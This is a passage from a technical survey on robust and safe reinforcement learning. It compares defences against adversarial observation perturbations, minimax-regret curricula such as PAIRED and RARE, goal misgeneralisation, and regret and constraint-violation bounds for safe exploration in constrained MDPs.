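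### Guessing what an attacker would disguise

Computing the exact belief requires the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham offer two substitutes that use only the current observation. Both sample states near the observation, ten by default, and weight each state by how much disguising it as the observation would change the policy's actions. The change is measured by KL divergence, written D below, which is zero when two action distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

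- Adversary-aware belief estimation (A2B) gives state s a weight of exp[ D(π(s), π(z)) ]. The more the agent's actions would differ between s and the observation, the more suspicious s is.
- Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation (A3B) gives it a weight of exp[ D(π(z), π(s)) / D(π(μ(s)), π(s)) ], where μ(s) is the most disruptive false observation that a 50-step PGD attack can find from s. The ratio compares the observation the agent received with the best one available to the attacker.

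Suppose two candidate states both differ from the observation by 1.8. The attacker could have caused a difference of at most 2 from the first state and at most 9 from the second. A2B gives each state a belief of 50%. A3B gives them ratios of 0.9 and 0.2, which lead to beliefs of 67% and 33%. The second state gets the lower belief because an attacker starting from it would probably have chosen a more damaging observation.

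The weights distinguish only weakly between states. If PGD finds the worst observation, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, so no state can weigh more than e (about 2.7) times as much as another. With ten samples, every state's belief then lies between about 4% and 23%. A3B is therefore closer to taking a plain average over the neighbourhood than to working out which state is the true one. This may be why sampling two states instead of ten barely changed its HalfCheetah score under MAD (4981 against 4986), although the paper attributes this to the exponential's preference for extreme values.

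Both rules also give their lowest weight to the observation being true, since a true observation doesn't change the agent's actions. So the belief assumes that an attack has taken place, and only λ allows for there being no attack. The rules assume that attackers want to change the agent's actions as much as possible. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe et al., 2026) considers attackers who want a particular behaviour instead, and A3B's weights could be misleading against them.

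For each task, the researchers trained five policies from different random seeds and tested each for 50 episodes. On the Walker2d robot under MAD, A3B scored 5025 and RAD scored 3922. On the highway, the scores were 23.2 and 20.6. In Pong, A3B kept 20.8 of 21 points and RAD kept 14. The paper doesn't explain the Pong result, which is puzzling because C-ACoE, like CCER, is a difference in rewards and should be zero on most steps of the game.

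The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief, because A3B also differs from RAD in how it uses ordinary reward. The researchers say KL divergence worked better than minimum reward as a measure of attack strength, but they report no scores for the alternative.

### Adapting to the actual attacker

Liu and colleagues object that a defence built for the strongest attacker gives up reward when attacks are weak or absent, as they may often be. Their system, Protected, starts deployment with a set of policies and adjusts how often it uses each one. The aim is to keep regret low over T episodes, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight facing the same sequence of attacks. A car that stayed parked would have high regret by this measure if at least one available policy could have driven it safely.

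The online algorithm EXP3 chooses the policies:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all policies in the set.
2. Before each episode it draws one policy at random, and the agent follows that policy to the end.
3. It divides the episode's total reward by the probability of having drawn that policy. A score of 50 from a policy with a 10% chance counts as 500, to make up for the episodes in which the agent didn't try it.
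4. It raises the probabilities of policies with high running totals and repeats.

For K policies and episodes of H steps, with at most one point of reward per step, the expected regret per episode after T episodes is at most 2H√(K ln K / T). With the five policies Liu and colleagues use, this bound is 20% of the maximum possible reward after 800 episodes, and reducing it to 1% would take about 320,000. After ten episodes, the bound exceeds the maximum reward and so guarantees nothing.

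The set has to be small because learning among all possible policies can be infeasible. Liu and colleagues prove this with an example in which the attacker always shows the agent the same meaningless state. The agent has two actions per step and gets a reward only at the end, if every action was right. It therefore has to guess the whole sequence, and for 20 steps there are more than a million possible sequences. They note that the proof relies on disguising very different states as one another, so it may not apply to small changes in smooth environments.

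Restricting the set also lowers the standard, because regret now compares the agent only with the policies in the set. If they all perform badly, the agent can have low regret and still perform badly. So during training Liu and colleagues look for non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for a new policy and an attacker that maximise the policy's lead over the best existing policy against that attacker, then adds the new policy to the set. Some problems need an enormous set, but three policies were enough to beat the earlier defences on all four simulated robots under the PA-AD attack.

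The choice of policies matters as much as the adaptation. Liu and colleagues also ran EXP3 on a set of three earlier defences, including WocaR. On Walker2d under PA-AD, that set scored 3158, while Protected scored 5803. The gap was much smaller on HalfCheetah, where the set scored 4328 and Protected scored 4411.

The experiments also included attackers who switched on and off. On the Ant robot, Protected's probabilities shifted after the switches, and its average reward stayed above that of the earlier defences. The best argument for the method is that it responds to the attacks that occur and doesn't have to stay cautious when there are none. Its guarantee is weaker against an attacker who reacts to the agent's choices because, unlike policy regret, it doesn't account for how that attacker would have responded to a different policy.

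Protected learns from complete episodes, including the ones that go badly. Liu and colleagues report that it found the best policy within 800 episodes, and often sooner. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham argue that this isn't acceptable for a self-driving car, which can't wait until after a catastrophe to adapt. It may be acceptable for a robot that only risks dropping parcels. Protected also needs an accurate score after each episode, so an attacker who could falsify the score as well as the observations might make it favour a worse policy.

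### How the two methods compare

The table gives average scores under PA-AD, which trains an attacker to plan over the whole episode. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham published all the scores.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 4148 | 3895 | 2387 | 2779 |
| RAD | 4233 | 3864 | 2403 | 2756 |
| A2B | 4393 | 3997 | 2441 | 2821 |
| A3B | 4478 | 4931 | 2580 | 3205 |
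| Protected, no adaptation | 2331 | 4480 | 2210 | 3103 |
| Protected, 10 episodes | 4522 | 5520 | 3221 | 4186 |
| Protected, full adaptation | 4411 | 5803 | 2896 | 4312 |

RAD outperforms WocaR under MAD, but the two perform about equally when the attacker plans ahead. A3B beats both on every robot, but by a wide margin only on Walker2d.

Under MAD, an attack that looks only one step ahead, Protected averages 5148 on Walker2d and A3B averages 5025, although the researchers write in their discussion of such attacks that their methods beat Protected "in all the cases, except Ant". Under PA-AD, the fully adapted Protected is ahead on Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. A3B leads only on HalfCheetah, by 67 points, and Protected's scores there have a spread of ±718.

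After ten episodes of adaptation, Protected's average was higher than A3B's on all four robots, though the HalfCheetah difference is again too small to matter. This weakens the objection about 800 episodes but doesn't remove it, since a car may not survive the first bad episode. On Walker2d under MAD, however, Protected scored 3410 after ten episodes, lower than its 3887 without adaptation.

When Protected can't adapt at all, the belief method A3B outperforms it on all four robots under the PA-AD attack. This is the fairest comparison for a system that has to work the first time.

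The comparison is slightly uneven in both directions. Protected trained against PA-AD attackers, the kind it faced here, while A3B trained without one. The scores for full adaptation match those Liu and colleagues had published, including the spreads. Liu and colleagues had selected the strongest of 108 trained attackers, whereas Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham trained theirs for 500 episodes, so the methods may have faced attacks of different strength.

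Average scores also hide the worst episodes, which matter most for safety. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports scores for these episodes too. Under the RS attack on Walker2d, its method, Advis, averaged 2263 in the worst 1% of episodes, while RADIAL averaged 1745. Both figures have a spread of about 800, so Advis's lead is uncertain. The same measurement would be useful for A3B and Protected.

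### Using more than one observation

An agent that remembers earlier observations can sometimes work out the true state even when the attacker disguises it. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe an environment with a state that the attacker can't disguise and that always leads to the same next state. An agent that remembers seeing the first state knows when it is in the second, whatever it observes there, while a memoryless agent can't make that inference. Kaplowitz and colleagues expect attackers to respond by misreporting states that weren't worth disguising before, so that the agent loses the clue.

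Experiments show mixed benefits. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham added an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, to A3B. Its HalfCheetah score under MAD rose only from 4986 to 5002, while the computation needed to calculate beliefs over several steps grew steeply. Without history, Protected scored 2241 on the same test, less than half its usual score, and Belaire and colleagues conclude that history is integral to the method. This is plausible for HalfCheetah and Ant, but Liu and colleagues say they used an LSTM only on those two robots, so something else must have lowered the scores without history on Hopper and Walker2d.

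Other researchers try to recover the true state with diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noisy data back into realistic data. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two such defences. DMBP reconstructs the state from the altered observation. A method by Sun and Zheng generates a set of possible true states and again trains the agent for the worst case, but only among states that are plausible under the model.

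Kaplowitz and colleagues go furthest in treating defence as a game in which both sides use memory. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Their algorithm splits each step in two. First the attacker chooses an observation while the agent makes a dummy move, then the agent acts while the attacker makes a dummy move. This turns the problem into a type of game that an existing solver can handle, and the algorithm finds strategies within a chosen margin ε of an equilibrium (this ε is unrelated to the size of the attack).

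The agent has to know the probabilities of its possible starting states. Zhang and colleagues showed that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the same is true of policies with memory. In their largest test, the agent plans 12 steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway, so the results can't be compared directly with A3B's scores over whole games.

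They also prove that an agent's equilibrium strategies are exactly those with the highest value against the worst attacker, so the method is maximin with memory. It offers a guarantee that A3B's rules of thumb don't, but it assumes an attacker who is always present and always plays well, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming.

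## How can regret decide what an agent practises on?

The defences against altered observations assume a single environment. Developers often don't know which environment their agent will face. They may be unsure how slippery a warehouse floor is, or where people will leave boxes. They can train the agent in many possible environments, but must decide which ones it should practise on most. Under minimax regret, they would choose the ones where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved.

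Because the comparator is the best policy for each environment, an environment where no policy can succeed has no regret. Consider an agent that has already trained for a while in three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long detour to the goal | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Solid walls around the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin would choose the third maze for practice because the agent scores lowest there, even though practice could not raise that score. Minimax regret would choose the second, where the agent could gain 6 points.

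### Planning with an uncertain model

A planner computes a policy from a model of the environment, without any practice. In an uncertain MDP, the model specifies only a set of possible values for its probabilities and rewards. Most robust planners used maximin, but Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, looked for minimax-regret policies, including for models with uncertain transition probabilities. They worked with samples of possible models and then calculated how large the resulting error could be.

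Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to calculate regret step by step. In any one model, without discounting, the regret of a policy from state s is

regret(s) = gap(s, a) + E[ regret(s′) ], where a = π(s)

The gap is what the agent loses by taking action a now, even if it acts optimally afterwards. If a driver takes a turn that adds 5 minutes to the trip and later another that adds 3, the total regret is 8 minutes.

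This lets a planner work backwards from the goal, as in ordinary planning. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes prove that their algorithm is exact when the uncertainties in different parts of the model are independent, but often they aren't. For example, rain slows every road at once, but a planner that assumes the worst at each junction separately may prepare for rain on one street and sunshine on the next. For these cases, Rigter et al. plan over "options", courses of action lasting several steps, and trade computation against solution quality. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026).

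### A designer that earns points for solvable failures

Planning methods need a model they can calculate with. For agents that learn by practice instead, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a second program to build the environments, or levels, they practise on. Developers specify only what may vary, such as the positions of walls, and the program chooses those details for each level.

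The usual alternative, domain randomisation, draws levels at random. Random walls rarely form anything like a maze, so the agent gets little practice with mazes. A designer trained on maximin makes levels too hard, since the surest way to keep the agent's score low is to make the goal unreachable.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, has three players: a designer, the agent that the developers want to train (the protagonist) and a second agent (the antagonist). They repeat the following loop:

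1. The designer builds a level.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The protagonist learns to make this number smaller, while the antagonist and the designer learn to make it larger.

The designer earns nothing if the level is impossible, because both agents fail, or if both agents solve it equally well. It therefore has to find levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions earn more reward, the designer does best with the easiest such level, because the antagonist scores higher there. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to find harder levels, so training forms a curriculum.

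Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy under two conditions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its strategy alone. The designer and antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing theirs together.

The second condition rules out a deadlock. Suppose both agents can solve only easy levels and the designer builds only easy levels. The designer gains nothing by building a hard level, because both agents would fail it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve hard levels, because none are built. This is a Nash equilibrium even though the protagonist cannot solve hard levels. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. They also note that training several agents together may never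 converge, so the theorem describes where PAIRED would end up if it did converge.

The experiments are still encouraging. Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes they hadn't trained on, with ten attempts for each of five random seeds. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained with a maximin designer solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. In another test, the designer applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once Dennis and colleagues lifted the limits on those forces, the maximin designer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's designer kept the task possible.

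However, PAIRED can only estimate regret, because the best possible score is unknown, and luck can inflate the estimate. In a level where every attempt has a 50% chance of success whatever the agent does, the true regret is zero. But if each agent makes ten attempts, the antagonist's best score will almost certainly be 1 and the protagonist's average will be about 0.5. The estimated regret is then about 0.5, so the designer is rewarded for building more levels like this one. Comparing the two averages would remove this bias, but Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best score made the designer's reward less noisy.

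### Restarting where the agent falls furthest short

A similar idea can direct practice within a single environment. Training episodes usually begin at the official starting point, so a driving agent that keeps crashing at the first bend learns little about the rest of the track. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, which stores states the agent has visited and starts new episodes from them. This is simplest in a simulator that can return to any stored state.

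RARE alternates between learning and evaluation. During learning, it stores states that seem informative, either because they are unfamiliar or because the network's estimate of future reward changes in a way that the reward just received doesn't explain. On the driving tasks, an evaluation follows every 10,000 of the 100,000 training episodes. RARE reduces the archive to between about 130 and 290 states, depending on the track, and runs the current policy repeatedly from each one. When it measures the probability of reaching the goal, it continues until the chance of an error above 5 percentage points is less than 5%. It then estimates regret:

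estimated regret(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s)

E_π(s) is the current policy's result from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. E_best(s) is the best result from earlier evaluations at nearby states. If there are none, RARE sets E_best(s) to 1, which directs practice towards unfamiliar states.

One version, RAREID, starts more episodes from states with high estimated regret. The other, RAREPR, chooses starting states at random. When the agent retrains on its replay buffer, a store of past experience, RAREPR samples more often from episodes that began in high-regret states.

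An agent can practise where its estimated regret is highest, meaning where its current results fall furthest below its best earlier ones. This can work better than the simpler rule of practising wherever it does worst, because some places are dangerous for everyone. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 40% of the time from a narrow alley, where its best earlier result was 45%, and 60% of the time from a wide bend, where its best was 90%. Choosing by estimated regret would send it to the bend, where it might gain 30 percentage points, while the simpler rule would send it to the alley, where it might gain 5.

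But E_best measures only what the agent has done before, which may fall short of what is possible. If an agent has always crashed nine times out of ten at some corner, its estimated regret there is about zero from the second evaluation onward, even if a good driver would nearly always get through. RARE adds 0.2 to every regret estimate so that no state disappears from training, but, worryingly for safety, it still can't distinguish a corner where the agent has always driven badly from one that is impossible to drive well.

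### What RARE's tests found

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with ordinary deep Q-learning and Go-Explore on two benchmarks. Go-Explore also restarts from stored states, but favours those it has visited least. In the first benchmark, Racetrack, a car has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall, and each attempt to change speed fails 25% or 50% of the time, depending on the track. In the second, a MiniGrid task, an agent has to open a door and avoid moving obstacles.

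On one track, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.50 for deep Q-learning, 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE. RARE also did better than the others on two of the three tracks in the main comparison and about the same on the third. In MiniGrid, deep Q-learning never found the goal, and both versions of RARE outperformed Go-Explore.

These results are harder to interpret as safety results for two reasons. Gros and colleagues averaged only over agents that reached the goal at all, so a method that often failed completely could still have a good average. A car can also miss the goal by running out of time, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that 26% of the cars crashed.

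They also tried to separate the effects of RARE's two parts, using a track with a narrow alley that limits how well any policy can do from there:

- Go-Explore practised almost evenly across the map but found no way through the alley.
- RAREPR with low performance in place of regret learned to get through the alley but spent too much of its training there.
- The full RAREPR practised in the alley less, and Gros and colleagues considered this enough.

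RAREID with regret also did significantly better than RAREID without it, both in reward and in reaching the goal. This is good evidence for using regret, though the track was built to show its advantage. The evidence for restarting from stored states is weaker. Go-Explore also restarts from stored states, so the comparison with it shows the benefit of choosing those states by performance, not the benefit of restarting. Gros and colleagues didn't test the regret estimate without the restarts.

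In a bachelor's thesis from the same university, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tested RARE on simulated robots and got mixed results. An episode ended at the first safety violation, and the survival rate was the share of episodes without one. On one circling task with a car, RAREID reduced the spread in survival rate between five training runs from 0.22 to 0.06, but its average was slightly lower. On the hardest circling task with a simpler robot, the standard algorithm SAC had a perfect average survival rate, and both versions of RARE did considerably worse.

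The most lopsided result comes from a task in which a car earned 5 points for each goal it reached and lost 2.5 for a violation. RAREID survived in 36% of episodes and ordinary PPO in 85%, but RAREID averaged 5.58 points and PPO only 1.30. Allowing for the penalties, RAREID reached about 1.4 goals per episode and PPO about 0.33. Scherer suspects that the PPO car survived mostly because it did so little. The two had about the same number of violations per goal, though this is a rough estimate from a single training run of each.

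RARE is designed to make the agent's policy safer *after* training. It deliberately puts the agent in dangerous states, an approach Gros and colleagues call "risk-confronting exploration". Scherer expected this to cause more crashes during training. Often it didn't, perhaps because the agents learned to avoid crashes sooner, but RARE is still a method for simulators.

### Rare levels that reveal the wrong goal

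Regret can also direct training towards situations that show whether an agent has learned the right goal. A mouse trained in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner might learn to go to the cheese or to the corner. The two policies look the same until someone moves the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner then runs skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

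*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training may miss the problem. If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze out of 1,000 and is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may therefore produce either a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that seeks the corner. But the corner-seeking mouse can have a regret of 1 in a maze where the cheese has moved, so a designer that maximises regret would choose that maze repeatedly until the mouse learned to look for the cheese.

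If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, a theorem guarantees that its expected reward is within ε of the best possible for *any* mixture of the levels in the set. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, that the set includes levels that would reveal goal misgeneralisation, and that the reward is correct on those levels. The last two assumptions are demanding because developers are most likely to overlook or mis-score situations they didn't think of. Maximin gives no such guarantee, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can permit goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little reward under any policy.

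To test the idea, they built three grid worlds:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner.
- In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish.
- In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The experiments varied the share of revealing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on revealing levels. Besides domain randomisation, they used two methods that select levels by regret. PLR⊥ samples random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept.

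Domain randomisation needed about 10% revealing levels to teach the right goal in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was revealing, but only if it was given the best possible score for each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate that score because their grid worlds are simple enough to solve exactly.

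Without that knowledge, the methods compared the agent's current average score in a level with its best score there so far. In the chest world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in the revealing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high score there by chance. If it has never done well in a level, its estimated regret there is low. This weakness, which RARE shares, steered training away from the levels that mattered most.

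These experiments support using regret to choose levels, but they also show that the result depends heavily on how well one can estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating it by training a separate agent to find the best possible score, as PAIRED does, or by using a network's predictions of future reward. They tested neither method in the chest world, where a separate agent would also have to find the chests.

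The regret-based methods also failed when revealing levels were too rare to find. PLR⊥ can't select a level that it never samples, and ACCEL's changes in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could, the agent trained with ACCEL learned the right goal even with no revealing levels in the original training set. In practice, developers would have to allow the right kind of change without knowing which proxy goal they were guarding against.

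### When the largest regret can't fall

Even a perfect estimate of regret can make training stall. Suppose two levels look identical, but the prize is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The agent may open only one door. The comparator is the best policy for each level, so it always opens the correct door. The agent can't do better than guess, so its regret is half the prize in each level and no practice will reduce it.

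Suppose there is also a third level, where the agent's regret is 0.3 of the prize but would fall to zero with practice. A designer that maximises regret never chooses this level, because it can get a regret of 0.5 from the others. By the minimax-regret standard, the agent is already as good as it can be, since its largest regret would still be 0.5 even if it had no regret in the third level.

The proxy-goal theorem avoids this case by assuming that the agent can see the level. For agents with a limited view, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound equal to the smallest regret that any single policy could achieve. If that term is large, the guarantee allows a lot of avoidable failure.

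*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy. Once regret can't fall any further in the worst levels, the method keeps the agent's behaviour there fixed and reduces regret in the others. In the example, the agent would keep guessing between the doors and start practising the third level.

Another proposal is to choose levels by "learnability", which is highest when the agent succeeds about half the time. This avoids estimating the best possible score, but it wouldn't help with the doors, where a guessing agent succeeds exactly half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralisation.

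## What do regret bounds promise about safety during exploration?

RARE puts an agent in danger on purpose, which is acceptable in a simulator. A robot that learns on a real factory floor can't practise that way, but it still has to try unfamiliar actions, some of which may be harmful, to find out what works best. Theorists have proved bounds on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns and on how far it exceeds a safety limit. The weakest safety bounds allow an agent to break the limit in half its episodes forever, and even the strongest apply only to the expected cost, not the cost of each run.

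### Two running totals

The standard model is the constrained MDP, which gives each action in each state a cost as well as a reward. For example, the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total cost over an episode, C(π), must not exceed a budget α. (Some authors write the budget as d, but here d will stand for a safety margin.)

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, judge a learning agent by two totals over T episodes:

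reward regret = Σₜ [ V(π\*) − V(πₜ) ]

constraint violation = Σₜ [ C(πₜ) − α ]

Here πₜ is the policy the agent follows in episode t, and π\* is the best policy within the budget.

Many theorems show that both totals grow no faster than √T, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For example, if a total is at most 10√T after T episodes, it is at most 100 after 100 episodes, or 1 per episode. After 10,000 episodes it is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. Cutting the bound on the average to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes.

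The constants can also be large. One bound from Efroni and colleagues grows like √(S·N·H⁴·T), where S is the number of states, N is the largest number of states an action can lead to, H is the number of steps per episode, and T is the number of episodes. If S, N and H are all 10, this comes to 1,000√T. An agent whose cost is at most 1 per step can't exceed its budget by more than 10 per episode anyway, so the bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 episodes.

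### A safe episode doesn't undo a crash

Suppose the budget is 1 per episode and an agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 2. It is 1 under budget in the first episode, 1 over in the second, and so on. After 1,000 episodes its net violation is zero, although it exceeded the budget in 500 of them. Its reward regret can also be zero, if the risky policy earns as much more than π\* as the cautious one earns less. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) describes an agent like this to show why a bound on net violation is a poor guarantee of safety.

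Efroni and colleagues call the problem "error cancellation". The stricter definition counts only the episodes that exceed the budget:

strong violation = Σₜ max( 0, C(πₜ) − α )

By this definition, the alternating agent has a violation of 500. Strong regret likewise counts only episodes in which the agent earned less than π\*.

Real algorithms can behave like the alternating agent. Many use a Lagrangian method, which trains the agent to maximise reward minus a weight times cost. The weight rises when the agent goes over its cost budget and falls when it stays under. A high weight makes the agent too cautious, so the weight falls until the agent exceeds the budget, and then it rises again. The average over all episodes converges to the right value, but individual policies may keep alternating between being too cautious and exceeding the budget.

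Efroni and colleagues proved √T bounds on strong regret and strong violation for algorithms that solve a linear program before each episode. For Lagrangian methods, they could only bound the net totals. This mattered because Lagrangian methods need much less computation. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, the larger of the two linear programs has on the order of a billion variables.

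They left open whether Lagrangian methods could have the stronger guarantee. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proved √T bounds for one such method, but it required heavy computation. The 2024 algorithm of Müller and colleagues is efficient. It damps the swings by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random and by slightly shrinking the penalty weight on constraint violations at every update, but its bound grows like T^0.93. At that rate, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √T bound. Later that year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) achieved a √T bound with another efficient method.

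Müller and colleagues also tested their algorithm in a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where reward and safety conflicted. The standard Lagrangian method kept breaking the limit, while the damped version settled on a safe policy. They had to tune the settings by experiment because the settings from the proof would have taken many episodes to show any benefit. The test is good evidence that cancellation is a real problem, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

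A bound on strong violation limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the total violation is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most 200 of them can have exceeded the budget by 0.5 or more. But the bound can't rule out violations altogether because, as Müller and colleagues point out, an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

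### Mixing in a policy known to be safe

An agent that must stay within budget from the first episode has to start with some knowledge. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give it a policy that it knows to be safe, such as doing nothing, together with that policy's expected cost β. The safety margin is the part of the budget that this policy leaves unused:

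d = α − β

If there are several constraints, d is the smallest of the margins.

Their algorithm, S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but assumes that the costs come from a fixed, unknown distribution. In each episode it does the following:

1. It uses past episodes to estimate what each action costs and where it leads, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate.
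2. It chooses a promising candidate policy. It estimates rewards optimistically and considers every policy that would meet the budget if costs were at the low end of their ranges. This keeps the best safe policy among the options, but the candidate may turn out to be unsafe.
3. It then calculates w, a pessimistic upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.
4. If w is within the budget, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin and follows the known safe policy for the whole episode with probability λ, or the candidate with probability 1 − λ.

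The weight of the coin is

λ = (w − α) / (w − β)

Suppose the budget is 10 and the safe policy's expected cost is 8, so d is 2. If the candidate's expected cost could be as high as w = 14, then λ is 4/6, and the agent runs the candidate in one episode out of three. The overall expected cost is then at most ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 14 = 10, which is the budget. As the agent gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and w usually falls. When w is 11, the agent runs the candidate in two episodes out of three, and when w is 10, it no longer needs the safe policy.

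Now suppose the safe policy has a cost of 9.9, so d is 0.1. The same candidate, with a w of 14, may run in only one episode out of 41. As d approaches zero, the agent follows the safe policy almost all the time and learns almost nothing about the alternatives. When d is zero, the safe policy uses up the whole budget and the guarantee no longer applies.

The regret bound gets larger as the margin d shrinks. For margins below 1, Stradi and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than √T/d². *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) improved this to √T/d. At a margin of 0.1, the factor multiplying √T falls from 100 to 10.

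The improvement comes from a better proof for the same algorithm. When there is one constraint and w exceeds the budget, the formula for λ can be rearranged as

λ · d = (1 − λ) · (w − α)

The left side is how often the agent falls back on the safe policy, times the margin. The right side is how often it runs the candidate policy, times the amount by which the candidate might exceed the budget. The older proof counted that possible excess in full, even if the candidate hardly ever ran. Zuo and Stradi weight it by how often the candidate runs, and each episode in which it runs also reduces the agent's uncertainty about it. This removes one factor of 1/d.

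### Finding a safer place to start

The known safe policy may have a small margin even though a much safer one exists. Zuo and Stradi write ρ for the largest margin that any policy could achieve. The algorithm they propose, MA-OPS, starts by looking for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, and uses the same kind of coin toss to stay within budget during the search. It then runs S-OPS with this policy in place of the original one. Its regret grows no faster than

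√T/ρ + 1/(d·ρ)

Suppose d is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1. After a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, the S-OPS regret bound is 100,000 and the MA-OPS bound is 11,000. With MA-OPS, the small initial margin adds a one-off 1,000 to the bound instead of slowing learning in every later episode. That term still grows without limit as d approaches zero. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that stays within budget in every episode can improve the MA-OPS bound's dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors.

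Stradi and colleagues also offer CV-OPS for agents with no known safe policy. It looks for one by trial and error, breaking the limit along the way, and then switches to S-OPS. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but that constant scales as 1/ρ⁴, which is 10,000 when ρ is 0.1, before any other factors.

The table compares these guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the environment.

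| Method | Starts with a known safe policy? | Regret | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Efroni and colleagues) | No | √T | √T |
| Damped Lagrangian (Müller and colleagues) | No | T^0.93 | T^0.93 |
| CV-OPS | No | √T/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ |
| S-OPS | Yes | √T/d | 0 |
| MA-OPS | Yes | √T/ρ + 1/(d·ρ) | 0 |

The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because they depend on averaging over the coin toss. The stricter definition stops one episode from offsetting another, but it still averages over the toss within each episode. In the example, once the coin has selected the candidate, the expected cost of that episode may be 14, which is over the budget of 10. Similarly, an agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two policies with expected costs of 0 and 2 has an expected cost of 1 every time, so its strong violation is zero. But it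 still runs the policy with an expected cost of 2 in about half its episodes, as the alternating agent did.

### Handing over control during an episode

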